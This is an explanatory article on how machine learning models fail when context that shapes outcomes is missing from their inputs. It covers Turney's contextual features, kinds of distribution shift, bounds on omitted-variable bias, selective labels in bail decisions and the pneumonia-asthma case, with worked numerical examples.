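# How machine learning models can take account of context outside their training features

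## What context is, and how it differs from ordinary features

In machine learning, context is information about a case's circumstances that changes what the other data about the case mean for a prediction. For example, a body temperature of 38 °C is a fair sign of illness in someone who has just woken up, but a poor one in someone who has just run five kilometres. A model that receives only the temperature must make the same prediction for both people. The same problem can arise when a hospital adopts another hospital's model, or when a bank keeps using a model built before a recession. The inputs look familiar but leave out a fact that would change their meaning.

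Most predictive models come from supervised learning. A developer gathers past cases, each with some inputs x, called features, and a known outcome y, such as a diagnosis or whether a borrower repaid. An algorithm fits a function to those cases that predicts y from the x of a new case, often as a probability. This assumes that past and future cases are draws from one probability distribution P(x, y), so that the relation between x and y in the training data still holds in use. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls this the default assumption. *CASP-DM*, a process guide for data-mining projects (Martínez-Plumed, Contreras-Ochando and colleagues, 2017), defines the assumption more broadly, so that the features and the cost of each kind of mistake must also be the same in training and in use. It adds that the assumption fails in many real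 applications.

### Primary, contextual and irrelevant features

In 1993, Peter Turney of the National Research Council of Canada gave "context" a precise meaning for machine learning. His paper *Exploiting Context When Learning to Classify* sorts features by what they add to a prediction. A primary feature helps predict the outcome even on its own. A contextual feature does not help on its own, but improves the prediction when combined with other features. An irrelevant feature helps in neither case.

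When software recognises spoken vowels, the sound spectrum is a primary feature. The speaker's accent is contextual, because knowing that someone is British doesn't show which vowel they are saying but does help in interpreting the spectrum. Their hair colour is irrelevant. When engineers diagnose aircraft engines, thrust, temperature and pressure are primary and the weather is contextual, because an engine performs differently in warm and cold air. Turney calls a primary feature "context-sensitive" when its meaning depends on a contextual one, as the meaning of a thrust reading depends on the air temperature.

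Turney, in *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, later put the distinction in terms of conditional probabilities. A feature X is primary if, for at least one value x and one outcome y,

P(Y = y | X = x) ≠ P(Y = y).

It is contextual if those two probabilities are equal for every x and y, but some set S of other features, with values s, makes X informative:

P(Y = y | X = x, S = s) ≠ P(Y = y | S = s).

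If no set S does so, X is irrelevant.

In *The Management of Context-Sensitive Features*, Turney imagines using an oral thermometer to distinguish sick people from healthy people, with some measurements taken in the morning after a good sleep and others just after heavy exercise. Turney gives no figures, so I have invented some. Half the people measured in each condition are sick. At rest, 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy have a high reading. After exercise, 100% of the sick and 80% of the healthy do.

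Suppose 100 of 200 people at rest are sick. If 90 of the sick people and 10 of the healthy ones have high readings, a person with a high reading has a 90% chance of being sick. Among 200 people who have just exercised, all 100 sick people and 80 of the healthy ones have high readings, so the chance of sickness given a high reading is 100 in 180, or about 56%.

| | At rest | After exercise | Both groups mixed equally |
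|---|---|---|---|
| Sick people with a high reading | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Healthy people with a high reading | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Chance of sickness before any reading | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of sickness given a high reading | 90% | 56% | 68% |
| Chance of sickness given a low reading | 10% | 0% | 8% |

Exercise counts as contextual because, as the third row shows, the odds are still even if all we know is that a person has exercised. The last column shows the best a model can do if its training data mix the two groups and omit exercise. Its 68% is correct as an average across both groups, but too low for everyone at rest and too high for everyone who has exercised.

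In this example, context changes how confident the diagnosis should be, but the best guess after a high reading is still "sick". Context can also reverse the best guess. Turney constructs a small distribution with a primary feature, a contextual feature and an outcome, each either 0 or 1. The outcome is 1 half the time. When the primary feature is 1, the probability that the outcome is 1 falls to 44%, so the best guess is 0. If the contextual feature is also 1, that probability rises to 53% and the best guess becomes 1. If the contextual feature is 0, it falls to 30%.

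The definition in terms of sets of features corrects an error in the 1993 version, which counted a contextual feature as relevant only if it added something once all the other features were known. Suppose the thermometer data include two columns that always agree, a questionnaire answer about exercise and an entry in a gym's log. Neither column adds anything to the other, so the 1993 definition would have classed both as irrelevant. Under the corrected definition, a column is relevant if it helps alongside at least one set of other features, and both columns qualify because each helps alongside the temperature reading alone.

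The definition is hard to apply to real data. In a finite sample, almost every feature will look primary because of some chance association with the outcome, so an analyst has to set a threshold below which differences count as noise. The number of possible sets S also doubles with each added feature, and with 30 other features there are more than a billion. Turney concedes that in practice the search has to be heuristic.

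Whether a feature is contextual often depends on the design of the study. In *Robust Classification with Context-Sensitive Features*, Turney could treat air temperature as contextual because engineers had deliberately implanted the engine faults, so the weather could not predict them. In the vowel recordings, every speaker said the same eleven vowels, so the speaker's sex alone could not predict the vowel. Neither is guaranteed outside the experiments. If cold weather caused some of the faults in a working fleet, for example, air temperature would be a primary feature.

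Turney's weakest classification concerns the age of hepatitis patients, in a task of predicting which patients would die. He could not tell from background knowledge whether age was primary, so he looked at the data. Adding age to the inputs of a simple classifier reduced its correct predictions from 393 to 390 out of 550, and he concluded that age was contextual. A difference of three cases is very weak evidence. The comparison also measured what age added to seventeen other features in one algorithm, whereas the definition depends on whether age predicts death when nothing else is known.

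The strict definition is narrower than everyday usage. Much of what people call context, such as the hospital, the region or the year, predicts outcomes by itself and also changes the meaning of other inputs. For example, a hospital that takes the most serious cases has a higher death rate, so knowing the hospital helps predict death even without a patient's chart. Turney's test still isolates the effect peculiar to context, which appears only in combination with other variables, so checking variables one at a time will miss it.

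### Recorded and hidden context

Recorded context is contextual information in the data, so a developer can give it to the model. Turney lists five strategies for doing so. Hidden context is information that affects the outcome, the label or the decision but is not among the model's inputs. It need not be contextual in Turney's strict sense. For example, smoking predicts heart disease by itself, so it would be a primary feature if it were recorded, but it is hidden context for a model that lacks it.

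Turney attributes the gaps to people taking context for granted and so neglecting to record it. The order of the records, or clusters among them, sometimes gives a clue to what is missing. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), a study of why models fail on data from new settings, lists other obstacles to recording context: limits on what an organisation can collect, privacy rules, and measurement errors.

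Place and time are the easiest sources of context to record. A forecasting contest that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe asked entrants to predict how many bicycles would be at each of Valencia's rental stations three hours ahead. The data covered 275 stations over two and a half years and included each station's position, the hour, the weekday, public holidays and the weather. But it would not have shown a football match or a closed street unless one of those columns reflected it.

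The population that the data come from is easier to overlook. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Samples from healthy men were hard to get, so the company took them from university students. A classifier could have separated the students from the patients almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption, but it would have been of little use in practice. Measurement practice is also a source of context. If a traffic camera's lens wears out, or one clinic takes temperatures in the waiting room and another after patients climb the stairs, the same recorded value can mean different things.

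Other context is private information, which the human decision-maker knows about a case but the model is not given. For example, a nurse may see a patient arrive out of breath, which the thermometer data does not record.

The purpose of a decision is a different sort of context because it can change the right action without changing any probability. A forecast of two bicycles at a station is bad for a group of four that wants to rent but good for a rider looking for a free dock. A 56% chance of sickness may justify a cheap second test but not a drug with serious side effects. For this reason, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list changes in costs and in the task itself as changes of context, along with changes in the data.

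### Three kinds of distribution shift

When context differs between training and use, the usual symptom is distribution shift: any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. The standard classification starts from two ways of factoring the same joint distribution,

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y),

and asks which factor moved.

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, P(x), while the probability of each outcome for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

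Label shift occurs when the frequency of each outcome, P(y), changes but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, an illness may become more widespread while its symptoms remain the same. Label shift is also called prior probability shift or target shift.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the same input. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, American states set different eligibility rules for food stamps, so households with the same attributes may receive them in one state and not in another. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) use the term only when P(x) stays fixed, while Reddy and colleagues require only that P(y | x) differs. Under this broader definition, a label shift usually brings a concept shift with it,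 because a person with the same symptom is more likely to be ill where the illness is common.

The thermometer example shows why it matters to tell these apart. Suppose a developer trains a model on people at rest, half of whom had high readings. A second clinic then installs the model and finds that 70% of the readings there are high. The clinic does not yet know who is sick, and at least three explanations fit the higher rate.

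| What differs at the second clinic | Sick, among all patients | Sick, among those with high readings |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: more high readings, each meaning what it did before | 66% | 90% |
| Label shift: more sick people, with the same readings for the sick and for the healthy | 75% | 96% |
| Hidden context: half the patients have just exercised | 50% | 68% |

The model returns 90% for a high reading in all three situations, which is right only under covariate shift. More readings would not help, since all three explanations predict the same 70%. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) studies how to estimate how common each class is in a new population, and it also finds that, under its assumptions, covariate shift and label shift cannot be distinguished from data alone. To find out which explanation is right, someone has to diagnose a sample of the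 new patients or know something about the clinic. Without any assumption about how the old and new distributions relate, the problem cannot be solved. *Dive into Deep Learning* shows this with a world in which the images stay the same and every "cat" label becomes "dog".

In the last row of that table, only the mix of patients has changed. A high reading still means a 90% chance of illness at rest and 56% after exercise. The change looks like a concept shift if the data include only the readings, but it would be a covariate shift if they also recorded exercise. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a model predicts heart disease from features such as obesity. The model is trained on the general population and tested on recent smokers in a rehabilitation centre, where the same degree of obesity is associated with a different risk.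 If smoking is the only unrecorded variable that differs between the two groups, the risk given both obesity and smoking is the same in each.

Reddy and colleagues generalise this by asking what the hidden variable affects. If it affects the outcome only through the recorded inputs, a change in it produces covariate shift. If it affects the inputs only through the outcome, a change in it produces label shift. Often it affects both directly, and then all the kinds of shift can occur at once. How often that happens seems to depend on the type of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in P(x) predominate in computer vision, where people label the same picture consistently, while changes in P(y | x) are common in tables of records, because the tables leave variables out.

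## How a missing context variable makes predictions wrong

A model that cannot see the context of a case can at best predict an average over the contexts in which the same inputs occur. Write c for the context, and split the probability of an outcome y for inputs x according to c:

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y, c | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c | x)

The first step adds up the probabilities of y occurring together with each context, and the second applies the product rule of probability. A model that knew both x and c would predict P(y | x, c). The weight P(c | x) is the share of cases with inputs x that come from context c.

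In the thermometer example, a high reading means a 90% chance of sickness at rest and 56% after exercise. Suppose the training data cover 1,000 people, of whom 100 have just exercised. High readings come from 450 of the 900 people at rest and from 90 of the 100 exercisers, so exercisers account for one high reading in six. The model learns

5/6 × 90% + 1/6 × 56% = 84%.

As with the equal mix earlier, this is right on average, since 455 of the 540 people with high readings are sick. But it is 6 percentage points too low at rest and 29 points too high after exercise. A test on more people from the same clinic would not reveal the problem, because they would come from the same mix. The test would show good calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match the rates at which outcomes occur.

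*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that adjust to context, describes several versions of this failure. When one group dominates the data, the model fits that group and neglects the rest, as it does here. When the groups are similar in size, the model may fit an average case that does not exist, which the survey calls a "phantom population".

The average across contexts can even show the opposite trend from every individual context, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose the people at rest are mostly patients, with a 60% chance of sickness after a low temperature reading and 90% after a high one, while the people exercising are mostly healthy athletes, with chances of 1% and 10%. The risk is higher after a high reading in both groups. But if nine in ten high readings come from people exercising and nine in ten low readings come from people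 at rest, the overall risk is 18% after a high reading and 54% after a low one. The model would therefore predict a lower risk of sickness for people with a high temperature.

### What happens when the mix changes

Now suppose a sports centre uses the first clinic's model, and 60% of the people there have just exercised. As before, half the people in each condition are sick.

| | Training (10% exercised) | Use (60% exercised) |
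|---|---|---|
| High readings per 1,000 people | 540 | 740 |
| Exercisers among people with high readings | 17% | 73% |
| Chance of sickness, high reading at rest | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of sickness, high reading after exercise | 56% | 56% |
| Chance of sickness, high reading overall | 84% | 65% |

The model still returns 84% for a high reading, but the correct figure is now 65%. As at the second clinic in the earlier example, this looks like concept shift although P(y | x, c) never changed. Only the weights P(c | x) did, and subtracting one average from the other shows how much that matters:

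P_use(y | x) − P_train(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) [P_use(c | x) − P_train(c | x)]

With two contexts, the average error is the difference in risk between them multiplied by the change in the share of one of them. In this example, exercise lowers the risk for people with a high reading by 34 points, and the share of them who exercise rises by 56 points, so their average risk falls by 19 points. If either factor were zero, the old prediction would still be right on average. A missing variable therefore causes this kind of error only if it affects the risk for cases with the same inputs and its distribution among those cases changes.

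Whether someone recorded the context decides how much of the old data is still useful. With exercise in the records, the developer can carry the 90% and the 56% straight over to the sports centre. Without it, the developer needs new diagnoses. (Both figures also assume that the recorded diagnoses are sound, which may not hold if hidden context influenced the decisions behind them.)

### Why reweighting by the inputs does not repair it

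The usual remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting. It weights each training case by P_use(x) / P_train(x), so that inputs more common in use than in training count for more. It requires only a sample of the new inputs, without their outcomes.

At the sports centre, high readings rise from 54% to 74% of the total, so each high reading gets a weight of 1.37 and each low reading gets 0.57. But the method gives every high reading the same weight, whether the person was at rest or had exercised, so the proportion of sick people among the high readings stays at 455 in 540. A model trained on the reweighted data still predicts an 84% chance that a person with a high reading is sick.

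Reweighting also makes the model look better than it is. The reweighted training data give an estimated squared error of 0.121, but the real error at the sports centre is 0.215. Squared error here is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for sick, 0 for healthy).

The correct weights are P_use(x, c) / P_train(x, c), which come to 0.44 for people at rest and 6 for exercisers. No formula based on temperature alone can produce these weights, because a person at rest and an exerciser can have the same temperature.

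### What it is worth to know the context

Under squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome given whatever the model knows. Without c, the remaining error is the variance of y given x. With c, it is the variance of y given both. The law of total variance, which splits a variance into a part within groups and a part between them, shows that the gap is

E[Var(E[y | x, c] | x)].

This is the spread of the informed predictions across contexts at each value of x, averaged over all values of x. If the informed predictions for each x are the same in every context, knowing c does not improve prediction.

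In the training data, the error without the context is 0.112 and the gap is 0.009. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) divides such a gap by the error without the context and calls the result a nonparametric partial R². By this measure, exercise accounts for about 8% of the variation in sickness that the reading leaves unexplained.

At the sports centre, the old model's error of 0.215 has three parts. A model with exercise as an input would still have an error of 0.169. Leaving exercise out adds 0.018, and using weights learned elsewhere adds another 0.028. Retraining on diagnoses from the sports centre would remove only the 0.028.

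Squared error treats every improvement in a probability as useful, but a decision-maker benefits only if the improvement changes what they do. Suppose a doctor treats anyone whose chance of sickness exceeds 70%. That threshold is right if treating a sick person gains 3 points and treating a healthy person costs 7, because the two balance when 3p = 7(1 − p). These are the totals for 1,000 people:

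| Who gets treatment | Training mix | Sports centre |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a high reading | 770 | −380 |
| No one | 0 | 0 |
| Only people at rest with a high reading | 900 | 400 |

Because the old model gives 84%, the doctor treats everyone with a high reading, which at the sports centre is worse than treating no one. A model retrained there without exercise as an input would give the correct average of 65%, and the doctor would treat no one. That avoids the harm, but the doctor could have gained 400 points by asking people whether they had just exercised.

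The doctor would need to ask only patients with a high reading. After a low reading, the chance of sickness is at most 10% in either context, so the answer could not lead to treatment. If the treatment threshold were 50% instead of 70%, the doctor would not need to ask anyone, because a high reading would justify treatment whether the chance of sickness was 90% or 56%.

### How often this happens in tables of records

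In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data. They built a benchmark called WhyShift from five datasets on income, changes of address, public health insurance, taxi rides and road accidents. They trained models on data from one place or year, tested them on data from another, and compared 22 learning methods in more than 86,000 configurations. To find out why accuracy fell, they used a technique from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) that attributes part of the drop to covariate shift and the rest to concept shift.

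The table shows the seven cases that Liu and colleagues selected to represent a range of shifts. The last column shows how well a model's accuracy in the first setting predicts its accuracy in the second, across all methods and configurations. A value of 1 means a perfect straight-line relation.

| Prediction | Trained on → tested on | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
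|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Long taxi ride | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

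Concept shift caused most of the fall in every move between places. It caused little of the fall between years, and none in the last case, which Liu and colleagues constructed by changing the mix of ages. The R² column shows that when concept shift is strong, models' rankings at home are a poor guide to their rankings elsewhere. Methods designed to cope with shifts or imbalanced data did not reliably solve the problem.

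Liu and colleagues' main finding is that concept shift caused more than half the loss in 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by over 8 points, and more than 60% of it in 70.2% of them. They give the number of such pairs as 169, but something is wrong with that count, because they also give 169 as the total number of possible pairs, which includes the New York case, where accuracy fell by only 6.4 points. Also, no whole number of pairs out of 169 comes to 87.2%. The two percentages would fit 41 and 33 pairs out of 47, so the evidence may rest on far fewer pairs than the paper suggests. The paper's introduction gives a third figure, 80%.

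The study of tables mentioned earlier, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* by Zeng, Liu and colleagues, covers 7,650 pairs and supports the same conclusion. But the two papers share authors, and all the pairs come from three American census datasets that both papers use, so this isn't independent confirmation. It is hard to say how far the result extends to hospital records or bank loans.

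Liu and colleagues conjecture that missing features can explain concept shift, though concept shift doesn't prove that a variable is missing. Their best evidence comes from moving a model from California to Puerto Rico to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. Its predictions transferred worst for graduates in fields such as management, business and education. Jobs in these fields depend on communication, and Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico. The dataset had no column for English proficiency, so Liu and colleagues went back to the census and added one.

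| | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Puerto Rico | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without English proficiency | 81.7% | 71.4% | 10.3 |
| With English proficiency | 81.8% | 79.7% | 2.1 |

The new column raised accuracy in California by only 0.1 points, so a developer testing features there would probably have discarded it. The averaging formula predicts such a small gain if nearly all Californians with a given job and education speak English well. The context then hardly varies among them, so including it improves accuracy very little until the model is used somewhere else.

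When the model moved from California to South Dakota, accuracy fell by a similar 9.9 points without the column, but adding it made no significant difference. Some other difference between the states must have mattered more. Liu and colleagues also picked the column after examining data from Puerto Rico, and they call the exercise a vignette, not a rigorous analysis. The exercise shows that one missing variable can account for most of a loss in accuracy, but it doesn't show that a developer could have identified that variable in advance.

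### Bounding the effect of something nobody recorded

The census already included a question about English, so data for the missing column existed. Often there is no such record, particularly with text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) examines how badly a language model could perform on new data if an unknown variable has changed.

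Some missing information was never in the text (X). These outside facts (Z) include who wrote a comment and who labelled it. Other information was in the text but was lost when software converted the words into a list of numbers, called a representation, h(X). Lin and colleagues assume that the expected loss for a given X and Z is the same in the old and new data. They also assume overlap, meaning that every combination of X and Z in the new data had some chance of appearing in the old. The thermometer example satisfies both conditions, with the reading as h(X) and exercise as Z.

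The analysis starts with a "doubly robust" estimate of the loss on new data. This estimate combines importance weights with a second model that predicts the loss, and it is accurate if either part is correct. But both parts use only h(X), so a hidden variable can bias both. Statisticians call the resulting error omitted variable bias, because it comes from leaving out a variable that matters to the estimate.

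Lin and colleagues adapt a formula that Chernozhukov and colleagues derived for estimates of cause and effect. Call the estimate based on h(X) the short loss, and the one based on everything relevant the long loss. Then

|short loss − long loss| ≤ |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

We can check the formula on the thermometer example, because its hidden variable is known. The short loss is the reweighted estimate, 0.121, and the long loss is the true value, 0.215.

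| Term | Meaning | Source | Thermometer value |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error in predicting the loss from h(X) | Data | 0.245 |
| ν | Size of the importance weights based on h(X); 1 if h(X) has the same distribution in both datasets | Data | 1.078 |
| C_Y | How much the hidden information would improve predictions of the loss | Assumption | 0.266 |
| C_D | How much it would change the importance weights | Assumption | 1.501 |
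| ρ | Correlation between the errors that its absence causes in the two | Assumption | 0.892 |

Multiplying the five terms gives 0.094, the gap between 0.121 and 0.215. A missing variable does harm only if it changes what the inputs mean and its frequency changes. C_Y and C_D correspond to these two conditions. The third assumed term, ρ, accounts for the possibility that the two effects are not fully correlated. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct a case in which a hidden variable fully explains both the treatment and the outcome but causes no bias because the correlation is zero.

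In practice, nobody knows the three assumed terms, so the analyst enters the largest values that seem plausible. The cautious choice for ρ is 1. With the other values as above, this gives a worst case of 0.226, slightly above the true loss. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that under some conditions, for instance when the observed residuals are Gaussian with constant variance, no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.

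Lin and colleagues define ρ as the square of the correlation, then square it again in the bound. Chernozhukov and colleagues define ρ as the plain correlation, between −1 and 1, which is the correct reading. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, the thermometer bound would be 0.205, which is below the true loss and therefore not a valid bound. Lin and colleagues also write the worst case as the long loss plus a penalty. Nobody can compute the long loss without the hidden variable, so the penalty has to be added to the short loss instead.

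To choose plausible values, Lin and colleagues compare a simple representation of the text, based on word categories, with a richer one from the neural network MPNet, and calculate the terms as if the richer one were complete. Where no richer representation is available, an analyst can delete known features from the existing one and measure the effect. Both methods use the strength of known information as a guide to the strength of what is missing. MPNet can recover details that word categories miss, but not facts that left no trace in the text.

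Lin and colleagues first tested the bound on competition mathematics problems. The old data were problems from MATH, and the new data were altered versions from MATH-Perturb, some with only superficial changes and others that need different reasoning. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solve the problems, then estimated its performance on the altered ones using six representations of the text. The doubly robust estimates were too high for both kinds of altered problem. To estimate how strong the hidden variables must be, they raised ρ × C_Y × C_D until the worst case matched GPT-4.1's actual score. The estimated strength was much greater for the problems that need different reasoning.

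That interpretation has a weakness if the hidden variable is familiarity with a problem. Lin and colleagues expected GPT-4.1 to have seen the MATH problems during training, but not the altered ones. The old data would then contain no unfamiliar problems, and the overlap assumption would fail. The terms estimated from data can also be unreliable. One of the representations, a set of word categories called Empath, produced a large negative estimate of ν², whose true value can't be negative because it is an average of squares.

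The other experiments used the worst case as a training objective, so that a model would learn to do well even if hidden variables had changed. In one, Lin and colleagues used Amazon reviews of musical instruments as the old data and reviews of office products as the new. They generated an artificial outcome from ten features of the text and hid a random selection of them in each of 100 runs. The more the hidden features mattered, the more their method outperformed ordinary doubly robust training. However, they gave the method the true values of C_Y, C_D and ρ in every run, which no real user would have.

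Two further datasets had no known answer, so Lin and colleagues tried 11 values for the product of the assumed terms. In EmoBank, people rated how positive each sentence seemed, and the old and new data differed in how positive the writers had meant to be. The improvement over the doubly robust method was largest at a product of about 0.8. In the hate speech task, where the old data were Reddit comments and the new data were Gab comments, it was largest at about 0.06. Above those values, the method was too cautious and performance declined. The best value differed more than tenfold between the two tasks, and finding it required labels from the new data, which developers who need the bound usually don't have.

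In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) calculate bounds on how important a feature would be if the missing variables were present. In credit data, the percentage of a borrower's accounts with a balance seemed important for predicting default when it was the only feature. Once they added other features, the range of its plausible importance included zero.

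In their method, the analyst imagines a separate model for each value of the hidden variable, such as one for people at rest and one for exercisers, and assumes a limit on how badly any of these models would fit the observed data. The method then finds every model within that limit and reports the range of importance across them. Donnelly and colleagues interpret a low limit as a belief that little of importance is missing, but the limit also has to allow for chance. If exercisers had the same pattern as people at rest, the correct thermometer model would still have a squared error of 0.09, so a lower limit would exclude it.

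## When labels depend on information the model cannot see

Recorded outcomes can depend on context hidden from the model, although the examples so far treated them as sound and only the inputs as incomplete. A person who knew more than the model may have decided which outcomes would become known, or may have changed an outcome by acting on what they knew.

### Outcomes known only for the people a judge released

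A judge who decides on bail has to predict what a defendant would do if free. The court later learns whether a released defendant returned for trial and whether they committed another crime, but it never learns what a jailed defendant would have done. In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem. Earlier decisions determine which cases have a label, meaning a known outcome that a model can learn from. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also uses bail as its example, and finds the same problem wherever a decision screens people in or out. A bank learns about repayment only from applicants it approved, and an employer learns about performance only from applicants it hired.

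Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. Half have a 10% chance of reoffending if released, and half have a 50% chance. The judge can tell the two groups apart, perhaps from how the defendants answer questions in court, and releases 90% of the lower-risk group and 20% of the higher-risk group.

| | Lower risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Released | 450 | 100 | 550 |
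| Released and reoffended | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| Jailed | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Jailed, but would have reoffended if released | 5 | 200 | 205 |

The data contain 95 offences by 550 released people, a rate of 17%. The true rate for people with this record is 300 in 1,000, or 30%. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the model estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means release, but the court needs P(Y | X). The model's estimate follows the averaging formula from the previous section, with weights set by the judge's release decisions. Lower-risk people make up half of the defendants but 82% of those released.

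As with the thermometer model, an ordinary test would not reveal the error, because the test cases would also be people the judge released. If the court started releasing everyone whose predicted risk was below 25%, it would release all 1,000 defendants and expect 173 offences, but there would be 300.

The error arises because the judge is good at telling which defendants are risky. If the judge had chosen whom to release based on something unrelated to risk, such as mood, the released defendants would have been typical of everyone with that record, and the model would have learned the correct 30%.

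*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* explains that in bail decisions the judge often sets an amount of money, and the defendant goes free only after paying it. The sample of released people therefore depends on who can pay as well as on the judge's decision. Those who pay have a financial reason to return for trial, so their behaviour may not show what they would have done if the judge had released them without bail.

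### The pneumonia model and asthma

Even when every case has a known outcome, that outcome may reflect what someone did about the case. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s research project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

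Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The danger was that the project planned to use the predictions to help decide which patients to send home. Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient with asthma and pneumonia has a 20% chance of dying as an outpatient and a 5% chance in intensive care. If 95% go to intensive care, about 6% die, compared with the 11% of all patients who died in the dataset. A model that predicts 6% is right about past patients, but a hospital that used it to send such patients home would raise their risk to 20%.

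The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, when a patient who died was compared with one who survived, a network gave the patient who died the higher risk 86% of the time. The figure was 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature. The team still chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could see that weight and change it. They assumed the networks had learned the same pattern, and knew how to correct it. But they worried that the networks might contain similar errors that nobody would find. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

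Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of model on 14,199 patients from one of the original datasets. It adds up a curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect every part. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect the same cause. They suggest deleting such terms or having an expert redraw them. However, deleting the asthma term only makes the model treat asthma as irrelevant. If asthma raises the risk for untreated patients, someone has to specify by how much, because the data contain few such patients.

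The explanation comes from doctors' knowledge of how hospitals work. The dataset cannot confirm it, because its 46 features cover medical history, examinations, laboratory tests and X-rays, but not treatment. In a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors' account is more tentative and includes a second cause: people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek care earlier. If they arrive less ill, part of their lower risk is genuine, and repairing the model by deleting the asthma term would discard that part.

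Doctors' judgments also entered the data through missing tests. The dataset recorded blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, as zero for patients without a measurement, and the model predicted a lower risk for them. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tended not to order the test for patients who seemed healthy. The zero therefore carried some information that only the doctor had. If a hospital began testing everyone, the model would lose that information.

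### When old records contain what the model cannot use

Sometimes the missing information is in the training data, but the model cannot use it when making a prediction. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) study this situation in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*. A confounder is a factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. Runtime confounding means that the training data include all the confounders, but the model cannot use some of them once it is deployed.

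The main example is the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A call worker hears an allegation of abuse or neglect and decides whether to order an investigation. A model can help by summarising the family's administrative history. The agency records the calls, but its software cannot process them quickly enough for the model to use. Race may also have influenced past decisions, and the agency may not want it as an input. The agency might exclude other information too, if users need a simpler model that they can understand. *Counterfactual predictions under runtime confounding* (Coston, 2021) gives a medical version, in which doctors use test results that a hospital's records do not store in a form the model can read.

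Let V be the inputs the model can use, Z the confounders it cannot use, and A the decision. The aim is to predict Yᵃ, the outcome if the decision were a:

ν(v) = E[Yᵃ | V = v].

The usual method discards Z and trains only on cases that received decision a. Coston and colleagues show that the previous section's formula for a change in the mix of contexts gives the resulting error, because Z is distributed differently among those cases than among all cases. In the bail example, A is the decision to release or jail, Z is the group the judge recognises, and the error is the gap between 30% and 17%.

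Suppose the judge's notes record which group each defendant belongs to, but the model cannot read notes on the day of a hearing. Coston and colleagues' simplest remedy has two steps:

1. Train a model on the released defendants using both the record and the notes. It learns risks of 10% and 50%.
2. Apply it to all 1,000 defendants, including those in jail, and train a second model to predict the results from the record alone. It learns the average, 30%.

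The second model needs only the record. Guessing the contents of the notes from the record would not replace them, because the guess would add no information to the record.

Their preferred method is doubly robust, like the estimate in the previous section. It also estimates π(v, z), the chance of decision a for a case with inputs v and confounders z. In step 2, it then replaces the first model's prediction, μ(v, z), with

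μ(v, z) + (1 if the case received a, otherwise 0) × (Y − μ(v, z)) / π(v, z).

Suppose the outcome model wrongly gives every defendant a 17% risk, but the release chances of 90% and 20% are right. Each released higher-risk defendant then counts five times, once for themselves and four times for defendants who stayed in jail, and the correction raises that group's average to 50%. It lowers the other group's average to 10% in the same way, so the overall figure is again 30%. If the outcome model is right and the release chances are wrong, the corrections average zero and the overall figure stays at 30%.

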